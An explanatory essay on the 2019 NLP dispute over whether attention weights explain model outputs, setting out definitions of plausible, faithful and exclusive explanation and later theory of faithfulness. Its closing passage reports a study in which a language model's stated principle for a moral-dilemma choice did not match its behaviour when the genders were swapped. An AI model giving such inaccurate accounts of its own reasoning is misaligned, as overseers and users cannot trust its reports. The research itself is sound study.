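# Exclusive, faithful or plausible: the definitions of explanation behind the dispute over attention weights

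## What are attention weights, and why were they taken as explanations?

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process language. It gives each position in a text an attention weight between 0 and 1, and the rest of the network uses an average in which positions with higher weights count for more. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translating English into French. Other researchers soon added it to networks that classify documents, parse sentences and answer questions.

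The weights are easy to display over the text they belong to, and many researchers came to treat them as explanations, assuming that the words with high weights had decided the output. In 2019 several researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, tested this assumption and came to conflicting conclusions. They disagreed partly about experiments, but more about whether an explanation has to be the only one available, a true account of what the network did, or merely an account that people find convincing.

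### From the words to the output

Suppose the main network in the 2019 experiments has to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. It first replaces each word with a list of numbers, the word's embedding. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace, whose paper opened the dispute, used lists of 300 numbers for most of their datasets. A bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network) then processes these lists twice, once from the first word to the last and once in reverse, updating a running memory at every word. The network joins the two memories at position t to form the hidden state hₜ.

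Next, a scoring function turns each hidden state into a single number. In the version that Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used, the score is

sₜ = c · tanh(W hₜ + b)

where training sets the values of W, b and c, and tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A function called softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1:

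αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. A final layer computes the probability ŷ that the review is positive:

h̄ = Σₜ αₜ hₜ  and  ŷ = σ(θ · h̄)

Here θ is another learned list of numbers, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the task is to answer a question about a text, the main change is that the scoring function also takes in a representation of the question.

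Training adjusts W, b and c, along with every other number in the network, to make predictions more accurate. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the resulting attention weights would make a good explanation. Bahdanau and colleagues used attention because earlier translation networks had to compress a sentence of any length into one fixed-size list of numbers, and did badly on long sentences. For networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

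Current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A transformer stacks many layers of attention, and each layer runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel. The base version of BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head computes a separate set of weights for every position, so a text of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) yields 2,880 sets of weights, where the LSTM classifier yields one. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the debate and listed 28 works that touched on it. Nine of those studied a transformer, and few examined how having many heads affects the question. Applying findings about one layer of attention over an LSTM to a current chatbot therefore requires further argument.

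### The heatmap and its readers

An attention heatmap shows the input text with each word shaded by its weight. The one below is for the review "loved this movie, good cast", which the network rates as positive. The review and the scores are invented, and the softmax formula converts the scores into weights.

| | loved | this | movie | good | cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
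| Attention weight | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Shading | ██ | ░░ | ▒▒ | ▓▓ | ░░ |

Most people who see this will conclude that the network classified the review as positive because of "loved" and "good". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, describe almost the same case, a five-star film review with large weights on those two words and small ones on "the", "and" and "movie". Serrano and Smith state the assumption behind this reading exactly. Readers presume that a position with a higher weight than another mattered more to the output.

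It is natural to assume that attention weights explain a model's output, because they are part of the computation itself and a position with a weight near 0 adds almost nothing to the sum. The weights sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility. The name "attention" also suggests a person's eye moving over a page, and the words with the highest weights are often the ones a person would have picked.

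Claims of this kind began with Bahdanau and colleagues, who plotted the weights for translated sentences and found that they matched intuition. For example, when the network produced the French "zone", the weight fell on "Area" in "European Economic Area", although the two words are at opposite ends of their phrases. They described a weight as the importance of a hidden state when setting out the mathematics, but as the importance of a position in the source sentence when discussing the plots, and gave no separate argument for that step.

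Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, described attention as "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", at least for tasks such as translation and summarization, where parts of the output line up with parts of the input. Jain and Wallace later quoted the sentence without this restriction. The restriction matters because a bilingual reader can check whether "zone" corresponds to "Area", but a verdict on a film corresponds to no particular word, so there is nothing comparable to check the weights against.

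Researchers still treated attention weights as explanations when the output was a classification. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) applied attention to Yelp reviews to predict their star ratings, and presented heatmaps of the weights for some of them. In one, much of the weight lay on "so much fun". The paper concluded that the model captures the key factors behind the sentiment, on the evidence that such heatmaps looked right.

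Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, went further and asked a physician to judge the explanations. Their network assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries, using a separate set of attention weights for each code. For 100 predicted codes, the physician saw a snippet of text from each of four methods and marked every snippet that adequately explained the presence of the code. The physician marked 46 of the snippets chosen by attention weight and 48 of those chosen by a method that looked for words resembling the code's official description. The physician rated 22 of the attention snippets "highly informative", compared with 20 from the word-matching method. Mullenbach and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the word-matching method, because they left out the cases where it found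 no match.

They concluded that attention identifies "meaningful explanations". But the physician accepted snippets chosen by word matching about as often as those chosen by attention. Word matching uses nothing from inside the network, so its snippets cannot explain how the network reached its prediction. The physician judged whether a snippet supports the code, and this test could not show whether the network relied on that snippet.

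The formulas give another reason for caution, because the hidden state at "movie" also carries information about other words. The LSTM reads the whole review in both directions before any weight is computed, and Bahdanau and colleagues wrote of their own encoder that each hidden state contains information about the whole input, with a focus on the nearby words. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at "movie" that comes only 80% from "movie" and 20% from "the" and "good". Dark shading on "movie" would then partly reflect attention to "good".

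The weights are also only one factor in the result. The number that the final layer turns into a probability can be split up by position:

θ · h̄ = Σₜ αₜ (θ · hₜ)

A heatmap shows αₜ but leaves out θ · hₜ, which is how strongly and in which direction the hidden state at position t pushes the output. A position can have a large weight even if its hidden state pushes the output neither way. And if all the hidden states push equally hard in the same direction, redistributing the weights does not change the output. This could happen, since each hidden state can carry information about the whole review.

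### Two distances

Testing the popular reading means changing the weights and seeing how far the output moves, which calls for a measure of each change. For outputs, Jain and Wallace used the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of predicted probabilities:

TVD(ŷ, ŷ′) = ½ Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − ŷ′ᵢ|

The TVD runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely opposed ones. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.95 to 0.94, that of "negative" rises from 0.05 to 0.06, and the TVD is 0.01. Jain and Wallace treated two outputs as effectively the same if their TVD was at most 0.01 in text classification, or at most 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers.

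For attention weights they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares each of two sets of weights with the average of the two, m:

JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m),  where KL(p ‖ q) = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ)

The JSD is 0 when two sets of weights are identical. It reaches its maximum, the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69), when they put their weight on entirely different positions. Suppose that in the invented review "loved" swaps weights with "this", and "good" with "cast". The heatmap now highlights the two wrong words, and the JSD between the old and new weights is about 0.42. A high JSD with a low TVD therefore means that the heatmap has changed a lot but the prediction has hardly changed. Serrano and Smith also report JSD, but for outputs, so their figures are not comparable with those for weights.

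### The papers of 2019

Jain and Wallace posted *Attention is not Explanation* in February 2019. They tested networks on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They concluded that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations, because the weights over LSTM hidden states agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, and because they could often find adversarial attention, meaning very different weights that left the output almost unchanged.

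Yuval Pinter, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, replied in a Medium post that spring, arguing that a second explanation does not disqualify the first. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper, thanking Pinter and Sarah Wiegreffe for comments. They conceded that an output may have more than one explanation and that the attention component itself might assign the adversarial weights a low likelihood, but they kept the title and the conclusion.

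Serrano and Smith, working independently, published their paper in June. They set attention weights to zero in trained classifiers, rescaled the remaining weights and recorded the effect on the decision. They concluded, in a milder tone, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

Wiegreffe, who had also worked on the medical-code study, and Pinter published a full reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, in August. They concluded that whether attention explains an output depends on the definition of explanation, and that Jain and Wallace's experiments had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. In their account the following year, they added that their own results varied with the task and the dataset, and warned against any general verdict on attention.

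### Plausible, faithful, exclusive

In this literature, an explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* makes the same distinction and adds that an explanation can have either property without the other.

Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the difference between plausible and faithful explanations with an AI system that predicts rain and is asked why. If the system answers with atmospheric pressure and cloud formations, its explanation is plausible, whatever the prediction was actually based on. Suppose the prediction was based on a belief that the god of thunder is angry. Then that belief is the faithful explanation. Few people would accept it as a reason to expect rain, but the system's designer needs to know about it because it shows what has to be fixed.

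An explanation is *exclusive* if no substantially different explanation accounts for the same output equally well. Suppose a lamp stays dark because the bulb has burnt out. If everything else works, that explanation is exclusive. If someone has also pulled the plug, "the lamp has no power" accounts for the darkness just as well, so neither explanation is exclusive, though both are true.

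## What did each side mean by "explanation"?

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) considers only faithful explanations, while *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) also considers explanations that need only be plausible. Comparing their arguments premise by premise shows where the two papers conflict and where they only seem to.

### Which words are responsible?

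Jain and Wallace asked whether the words with high weights are "responsible for model outputs", and treated this as a question about faithful explanation. If attention weights are faithful, they reasoned, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output. Their argument about agreement runs:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a network's outputs, they correlate with other measures of each word's importance.
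2. In recurrent networks such as the LSTM classifier, they correlate only weakly and inconsistently.
3. Therefore, attention weights do not faithfully explain the outputs of those networks.

Wiegreffe and Pinter reject neither premise. They found these experiments convincing and concentrated on the argument about exclusivity:

1. If a heatmap explains an output, no very different heatmap explains that output equally well. *(Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this for explanations that need only be plausible.)*
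2. For many texts, one can replace the attention weights with very different ones and leave the output almost unchanged.
3. Weights that leave the output almost unchanged explain it as well as the original weights do. *(Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this.)*
4. Therefore, the original heatmap does not explain the output for those texts.

Jain and Wallace support the first of these premises with the example of a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". The network gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. The original weights highlight "waste", while adversarial weights highlight "was" and leave the probability at 0.01. Jain and Wallace write that "waste" and "was" "cannot simultaneously be responsible", but offer no further argument for this. Wiegreffe and Pinter use the word "exclusive" for the requirement. Jain and Wallace describe their experiments as measuring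 how far a heatmap "uniquely induces an output".

They also state a milder requirement. When an output has several explanations, they would want the model to highlight all of them, though they allow that some people may be content with one sufficient explanation. A heatmap that shows only one of two good reasons fails this requirement because it is incomplete, even though it is not false.

When Jain and Wallace call adversarial weights "equally plausible", they mean that the two heatmaps are equally good candidates for the explanation, since the network gives the same output with either. A reader who knows the later literature will take the phrase to mean that people find both heatmaps convincing, but hardly anyone would believe that a review is negative because it contains "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter sometimes use "plausible" in this ordinary sense, although their argument depends on the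 technical one.

### An explanation that need only be plausible

Wiegreffe and Pinter have one objection to the adversarial weights and another to the definition. The objection to the weights is:

1. A set of weights is a rival explanation only if a trained network could have produced it. *(Jain and Wallace do not require this.)*
2. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights of a finished network, separately for each text, and trained no network to produce the new ones.
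3. Therefore, they have not shown that rival explanations exist.

Jain and Wallace had conceded that the attention component might assign a low likelihood to alternative attention weights. They still hold that if such weights give the same prediction, nobody can conclude that the network made the prediction *because* of its original weights.

The objection to the definition is:

1. An explanation has to be plausible, but need not be faithful. *(Jain and Wallace reject this, since they ask why the network made its prediction.)*
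2. A second explanation does not make the first one less plausible.
3. Therefore, the existence of other heatmaps is no objection to attention as explanation, and only human judges can say whether a heatmap explains an output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if one accepts the weaker definition, the exclusivity objection fails. They also grant that if explanation means transparency, exclusivity is a well-defined requirement. In that case, people cannot understand a network by looking at its attention if it can produce very different weights for the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace consulted no human judges, but they consulted none themselves and left that to future work.

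### What the cited sources say

Section 5 of Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper separates transparency, explainability and interpretability, using definitions from several earlier papers that are not fully consistent with one another. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses interpretability as the general term for both transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a finished model, often without showing how it works. One form of transparency, decomposability, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A stricter form, simulatability, requires that a person could work through the entire calculation in a reasonable time.

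Wiegreffe and Pinter regard attention weights as partly transparent in the sense of decomposability, because a weighting of hidden states is easy to understand. They place Jain and Wallace's notion of responsibility closer to simulatability. Neither placement is convincing. Simulatability requires that a person could work through the model by hand. Nobody could do that with an LSTM, so attention would have failed the test before anyone ran an experiment, and Jain and Wallace asked only which words produced the output. Decomposability, according to Lipton, also requires inputs that people can interpret individually, but the inputs to attention are hidden states, which combine information from several words.

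Wiegreffe and Pinter cite Rudin and Riedl for the weaker definition. Rudin's *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) describes an explanation as a separate model meant to summarize the behaviour of an opaque one. Wiegreffe and Pinter paraphrase this as a plausible but not necessarily faithful reconstruction of the decision. They added the word "plausible", and Rudin considered the lack of faithfulness a fault. In one of Rudin's examples, a model uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether the police will arrest a released prisoner again. Because both correlate with race in the data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly accurately with a rule about race, but it would misrepresent how the first model works. Rudin proposes calling such explanations summaries of predictions, and argues for "interpretable" models, whose own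 workings provide a faithful explanation. Attention weights would not be an explanation under Rudin's definition, because they are part of the network itself.

Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, gives better support for the weaker definition. People explaining their actions do not know which neural events led to them. They invent a story that fits what they know about themselves, and others accept it, knowing that it is not exact. Riedl wants AI systems to offer non-experts similar stories, which he calls rationales, though in text classification that word usually means a subset of the input words. The method is to collect explanations from people doing a similar task and train a network to translate the system's internal state into similar language. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), which Riedl co-wrote, openly trades an accurate view of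 the system's decisions for an immediate answer. An earlier paper on the technique, *Rationalization* (2017), still used "explanation" to imply an accurate account, but did not require the human-like story to be accurate.

Jain and Wallace took the word "faithful" from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, where an explanation is reliable information about the rules that a classifier implicitly follows. Wiegreffe and Pinter connect this citation with the demand that a prediction have only one correct explanation, or a few closely related ones, but Ross and colleagues make no such demand. In one experiment they created small images that a network could classify by either of two rules: whether the four corner pixels had the same colour, or whether three pixels at the top all had different colours. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every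 time. When penalized strongly enough for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule, and with intermediate penalties it used a mixture.

The same data therefore allowed two explanations, but each applied to a differently trained network. A complete explanation of the mixed network would have to mention both rules. The exclusivity requirement comes from Jain and Wallace's own reasoning about "waste" and "was", not from the definition they cite.

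Finale Doshi-Velez is a source for both sides. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite a 2017 paper by Doshi-Velez and Been Kim for its warning that researchers should say what kind of explanation a task needs before applying a general test. They also borrow its term "functionally-grounded" for their experiments, which use substitute tasks instead of human judges.

### Three demands on faithful attention

In the slides for their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter list exclusivity under faithful explanation and leave it out under plausible explanation. They then say that attention, as a faithful explanation, should be necessary, hard to manipulate, and useful out of context.

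"Necessary" means that the network needs its attention component to perform well. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks in which every position had the same weight. On the task of telling business news from world news, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset because they see no point in explaining a prediction by a component that the network can do without. On the task of detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The requirement applies to the whole component across a dataset and does not require any highlighted word to be necessary for a particular output.

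"Hard to manipulate" means that networks trained to attend differently should not give similar predictions. If they do, attention weights "might be bad for explanation", according to the slides. This is close to Jain and Wallace's exclusivity requirement, except that the alternative weights must come from a trained network.

The last requirement is that the weights should still be useful to a simpler network that processes each word separately, without its context. Wiegreffe and Pinter took the weights learned by the LSTM classifier and kept them fixed in such a network. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.753, compared with 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 when all weights were equal. They infer that the weights contain some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on the model. This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but weaker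 evidence that they are faithful, because a word can help the second network even if the first did not rely on it.

In a poster, Wiegreffe (2019) says the three demands should hold if attention is a faithful explanation. Failing one would then be evidence that attention is not faithful, but meeting all three would not prove that it is.

### The correlations that both sides accepted

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of importance. The gradient measure is how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the input at one word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out measure is how far the output moves, in total variation distance, when one deletes the word and runs the network again. To compare two measures they used Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words in a text and checks whether both measures rank the pair in the same order:

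τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings. These are some of the averages Jain and Wallace report. The averages for the three classification tasks cover the texts the network assigned to the first of the two classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, recurrent encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder |
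|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two measures rank about 68 of every 100 pairs in the same order, compared with 50 expected by chance. The correlation is weak, but it was statistically significant for nearly every IMDb review because long texts contain many pairs.

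The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so each hidden state contains information about only its own word. Attention agrees with gradients much better in this encoder than in the recurrent one. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the recurrent encoder's hidden states mix information from different words.

Some of the weakness may come from τ itself, which counts a reversal between two unimportant words as heavily as any other. Suppose that two measures give these invented scores to a five-word review:

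| | loved | this | movie | good | cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Other measure | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Both score "loved" and "good" highest, and a reader would see almost the same heatmap. But they rank "this", "movie" and "cast" in opposite orders, so they disagree on three of the ten word pairs, and τ is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, close to the IMDb figure. Pearson's r, which compares the sizes of the scores, is above 0.99. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) recommends Pearson's r for this reason, and reports higher agreement between importance measures with r than with τ.

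Jain and Wallace acknowledged the problem and had a partial answer. Noise from unimportant words should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet on average these two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Noise should also affect the averaging encoder, but the correlations there were high. So noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it makes a figure such as 0.37 hard to interpret by itself. Jain and Wallace also admitted that attention might agree well with the other measures about the few most important words, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

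### What a weak correlation can show

Jain and Wallace say they do not regard gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth. But as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out, a correlation test assumes that one of the measures is nearly ideal, since otherwise there is no reason to want a high correlation with it. Neely and colleagues made this objection in *Order in the Court* (2021). They compared five other importance measures with one another and with attention, and found little agreement overall, especially in a transformer. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), they ask why attention should correlate with measures that do not correlate with one another. Bibal and colleagues observe that this challenges a premise both sides of the 2019 dispute shared.

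How much the objection matters depends on what a heatmap is meant to show. If it is meant to show which words would change the output most if deleted, leave-one-out measures exactly this for single words, so a τ of 0.30 is direct evidence against the heatmap, without assuming an ideal measure of importance. If it is meant to show only which hidden states got the most weight in the network's average, it is correct by definition, so no correlation could refute it.

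Most readers instead want to know which words the network relied on. Neither gradients nor deletions provide ground truth for that. If two measures rank the words very differently, at least one is a poor guide to what the network relied on, but we cannot tell which from the correlation alone. Ross and colleagues call gradients "necessarily faithful" because they describe how the output responds to small changes, but warn that they can shrink to almost nothing when the network is confident.

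The correlation τ is 0.65 with one encoder and 0.37 with the other, although the gradient measure and the IMDb reviews are the same. This difference supports Jain and Wallace's suspicion that a weight on a hidden state is a poor guide to the word displayed at that position once the encoder has mixed the words together.

### The verbal and the factual disagreement

Part of the dispute disappears once each side says which kind of explanation it means. Jain and Wallace conclude that attention weights over LSTM states do not *faithfully* explain outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter, drawing on Rudin and Riedl, allow that the weights may explain them *plausibly*. Both claims can be true of the same heatmap, so no experiment could decide between them. Lipton had already asked that every claim about interpretability specify a definition. Jain and Wallace did so in their introduction, but they left the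 definition out of their title and their conclusion that attention provides no "meaningful explanations", so Wiegreffe and Pinter had good reason to object.

Their disagreement about faithful explanation is largely about whether a network can learn very different attention weights and still make the same predictions, and how much attention weights vary between ordinary training runs. These are factual questions that researchers can answer by training more networks, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did.

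More training cannot settle whether a faithful explanation has to be exclusive, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are not consistent on this question. Early in their paper they argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation", without limiting the point to plausible explanations. In section 5 and in the slides they treat exclusivity as a reasonable demand on faithful ones. The mixed network of Ross and colleagues supports their earlier position, because it follows two rules at once and an explanation that covers only one of them is incomplete but not false.

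## What makes an explanation faithful to a model?

In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg surveyed how NLP researchers were testing whether explanations were faithful, and found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Jacovi and Goldberg then ask what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two of them.

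Researchers had no agreed definition of faithfulness, so they had been testing for properties they thought a faithful explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced these tests to three assumptions, which they described but did not endorse. In the table, a "method" is any procedure for producing explanations, such as displaying a network's attention weights.

| Assumption | Content | Corollary |
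|---|---|---|
| Model | Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. | A method is unfaithful if it explains two such models differently. An explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's. |
| Prediction | On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. | A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. |
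| Linearity | Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest. | Under certain circumstances, a heatmap can be faithful. |

Jacovi and Goldberg associate the two sides of the 2019 dispute with different assumptions. Jain and Wallace rely on the prediction assumption, since they compared different heatmaps for the same text and output. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the model assumption, since they asked for a second trained network with the same predictions.

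The second placement fits better. An adversarial model meets the corollary's conditions because the same method then produces different heatmaps for two models that agree. Jain and Wallace had only one model, and displaying its attention weights for a given text always produces the same heatmap. The corollary of the prediction assumption applies to their experiment only if we count weights that the network never computed as a possible output of the method.

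### Same predictions, different steps

The model assumption fails for ordinary computer programs. Quicksort and mergesort, the example in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, are different algorithms that produce the same sorted list. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort splits it into (3, 1) and (4, 2), sorts each half, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Quicksort picks one number, say 3, moves the smaller numbers in front of it and the larger ones behind it, and then does the same within each group. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, but only mergesort compares 4 with 2, which it does when sorting the second half. Quicksort compares each of them with 3 and puts them in different groups.

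So "the program compared 4 with 2" is true of mergesort and false of quicksort. A method that reported the comparisons correctly would give different explanations for two programs with identical outputs, so the corollary would count it as unfaithful. Neural networks can also give the same outputs for different reasons. Ross and colleagues made images that fit two rules at once, so a network that had learned the corner rule could agree on all of them with one that had learned the other. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) calls agreement on every input the weakest form of equivalence between algorithms, because infinitely many algorithms agree with any given one over a finite set of inputs.

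Only one direction of the "if and only if" is false. Two models that reason in the same way do make the same predictions, at least if neither involves chance. This is enough to support the corollary that an explanation cannot be a correct and complete account of a model's reasoning if it leads to different decisions from the model's. The corollary about two models that agree needs the other direction, that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, and the sorting programs are a counterexample to that. Two networks with different attention weights but the same predictions may work differently, in which case each heatmap could be faithful to its own network.

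The model assumption can be kept if "reasoning process" means only the relation between inputs and outputs. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) takes this approach. It defines an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a second function g that approximates f and that people can interpret. Under this definition, a description of mergesort is a perfect explanation of quicksort. That may be enough for someone who wants to know what quicksort will return, but it would mislead a programmer looking for a fault in quicksort.

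### Similar inputs and interacting words

An invented example shows that the prediction assumption can fail. Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan to anyone with an income below 20,000 or debts above 50,000. One applicant earns 19,900 and owes 49,900, and another earns 20,100 and owes 50,100. The program refuses the first because of income and the second because of debt. The applications are almost the same and the outcomes are identical, yet faithful explanations of the two refusals have to give different reasons.

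The assumption is safest when the two inputs are identical, because a network without randomness then repeats the same calculation. Jain and Wallace kept the text identical but overwrote the attention weights, so the network performed a different calculation the second time.

The linearity assumption fails whenever words interact. Suppose a classifier scores phrases, with positive numbers for praise. "Good" alone scores 2, "not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −2. If the words contributed independently, "not good" would score 2 + 0 = 2. Adding "good" raises the score by 2 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 2 when "not" is present, so no single number describes what "good" contributes.

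In the LSTM classifier, the hidden states contribute independently to the final sum once the attention weights are fixed. But a heatmap displays the words, which don't contribute independently, because the hidden state at "good" depends on whether "not" came before it.

This does not rule out every heatmap. Shading both "not" and "good" would correctly show that the score depends on both words. The shading would be wrong only if it were read as a claim that each word contributes separately. Jacovi and Goldberg wrote that the criticism of the linearity assumption was justified, and the corollary they drew from the assumption is cautious.

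### Does an explanation have to lose information?

If the assumptions are this fragile, a determined critic can always find a case in which a method fails. Jacovi and Goldberg saw paper after paper use counterexamples to show that some method was not faithful, and they expected the same to happen to any new method. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so by definition it loses information. The explanation and the reasoning must then diverge on some inputs, by the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some pigeons must share), and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn".

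They do not spell out the counting, but it can be done as follows. A classifier that registers only whether each of ten words is present has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to divide those inputs into positive and negative. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ possible explanations of up to 100 characters, at 8 bits each. Nearly all of the classifiers must therefore share an explanation with others that treat some input differently, so nobody could work out from the explanation alone what each of them does.

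A short explanation can describe some classifiers completely, such as one that labels a text positive if and only if it contains "good". Rao makes the condition exact by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation with a lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must differ from it on some input, because if the two agreed everywhere they would be the same function and have the same complexity. Since this measures the complexity of the function rather than the size of the network, a network with a billion parameters that had learned a one-line rule would have a one-line explanation.

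Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the calculation. They require a completely faithful explanation to let a reader with a suitable program compute the probabilities of the model's outputs for any input. Leaving out small terms, they prove that

E[log perplexity] + length of the explanation ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the correct outputs, and C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output Y from the input X. If correct outputs are complex, either the model predicts badly or the explanation is long. People cannot take in an explanation of unlimited length, so Suzuki and Wang advise giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

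Their inequality meaningfully constrains explanations of systems that write essays or generate images, but it hardly constrains explanations of the classifiers in the 2019 dispute, which output "positive" or "negative". A very short program can print either word, so the right-hand side is a small constant, and even a brief explanation satisfies the inequality.

An explanation can also omit information without being wrong. "The network relied on the word 'good'" leaves out almost everything about the network and may still be true. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument succeeds against explanations that are meant to represent the whole model. It succeeds against a heatmap for a single review only if the heatmap is meant to explain completely how the network handled that review.

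### What would a grade measure?

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed asking whether a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, rather than whether it is faithful. They suggested grading faithfulness by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. They also suggested grading it by region of input. Even if a method fails in general, researchers might be able to say with some confidence that its explanations are faithful for a group of similar texts, or for a single text. They left the formal definition of a grade to others.

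Later theory supports grading by region. Rao proves that an explanation meant for a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than one for all inputs and still be accurate within that range. Rao also defines two measures of error that could be used in a grade. The expected error is the average disagreement between explanation and model over the inputs that occur in practice, and the worst-case error is the largest disagreement on any input. If an explanation correctly predicts a classifier's verdict for 99 of 100 equally common texts, and a wrong prediction counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the expected error is 0.01 and the worst-case error is 1. The expected error may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how the classifier usually behaves, but a hospital where even one wrong prediction is unacceptable needs the worst-case error.

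An average faithfulness score also depends on which inputs are common. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single explanation that simplifies a model stays faithful under every distribution of inputs. The proof gives more weight to a rare region where the explanation is wrong, which exposes the explanation's error even though the model performs as well as before. A faithfulness score therefore has to come with a description of the inputs it covers.

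Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that Jacovi and Goldberg had left the practical details under-specified, and supplied a graded score. They studied explanations that language models write of their own answers. In a typical case, a model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains the answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to guess what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

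NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in a predictor's accuracy that the explanation delivers. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3. A negative score means that the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues took the similar cases from real datasets and let them differ in up to two features. They criticise earlier tests for changing only one concept at a time, because such tests cannot show whether an explanation captures how concepts interact. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards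 four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

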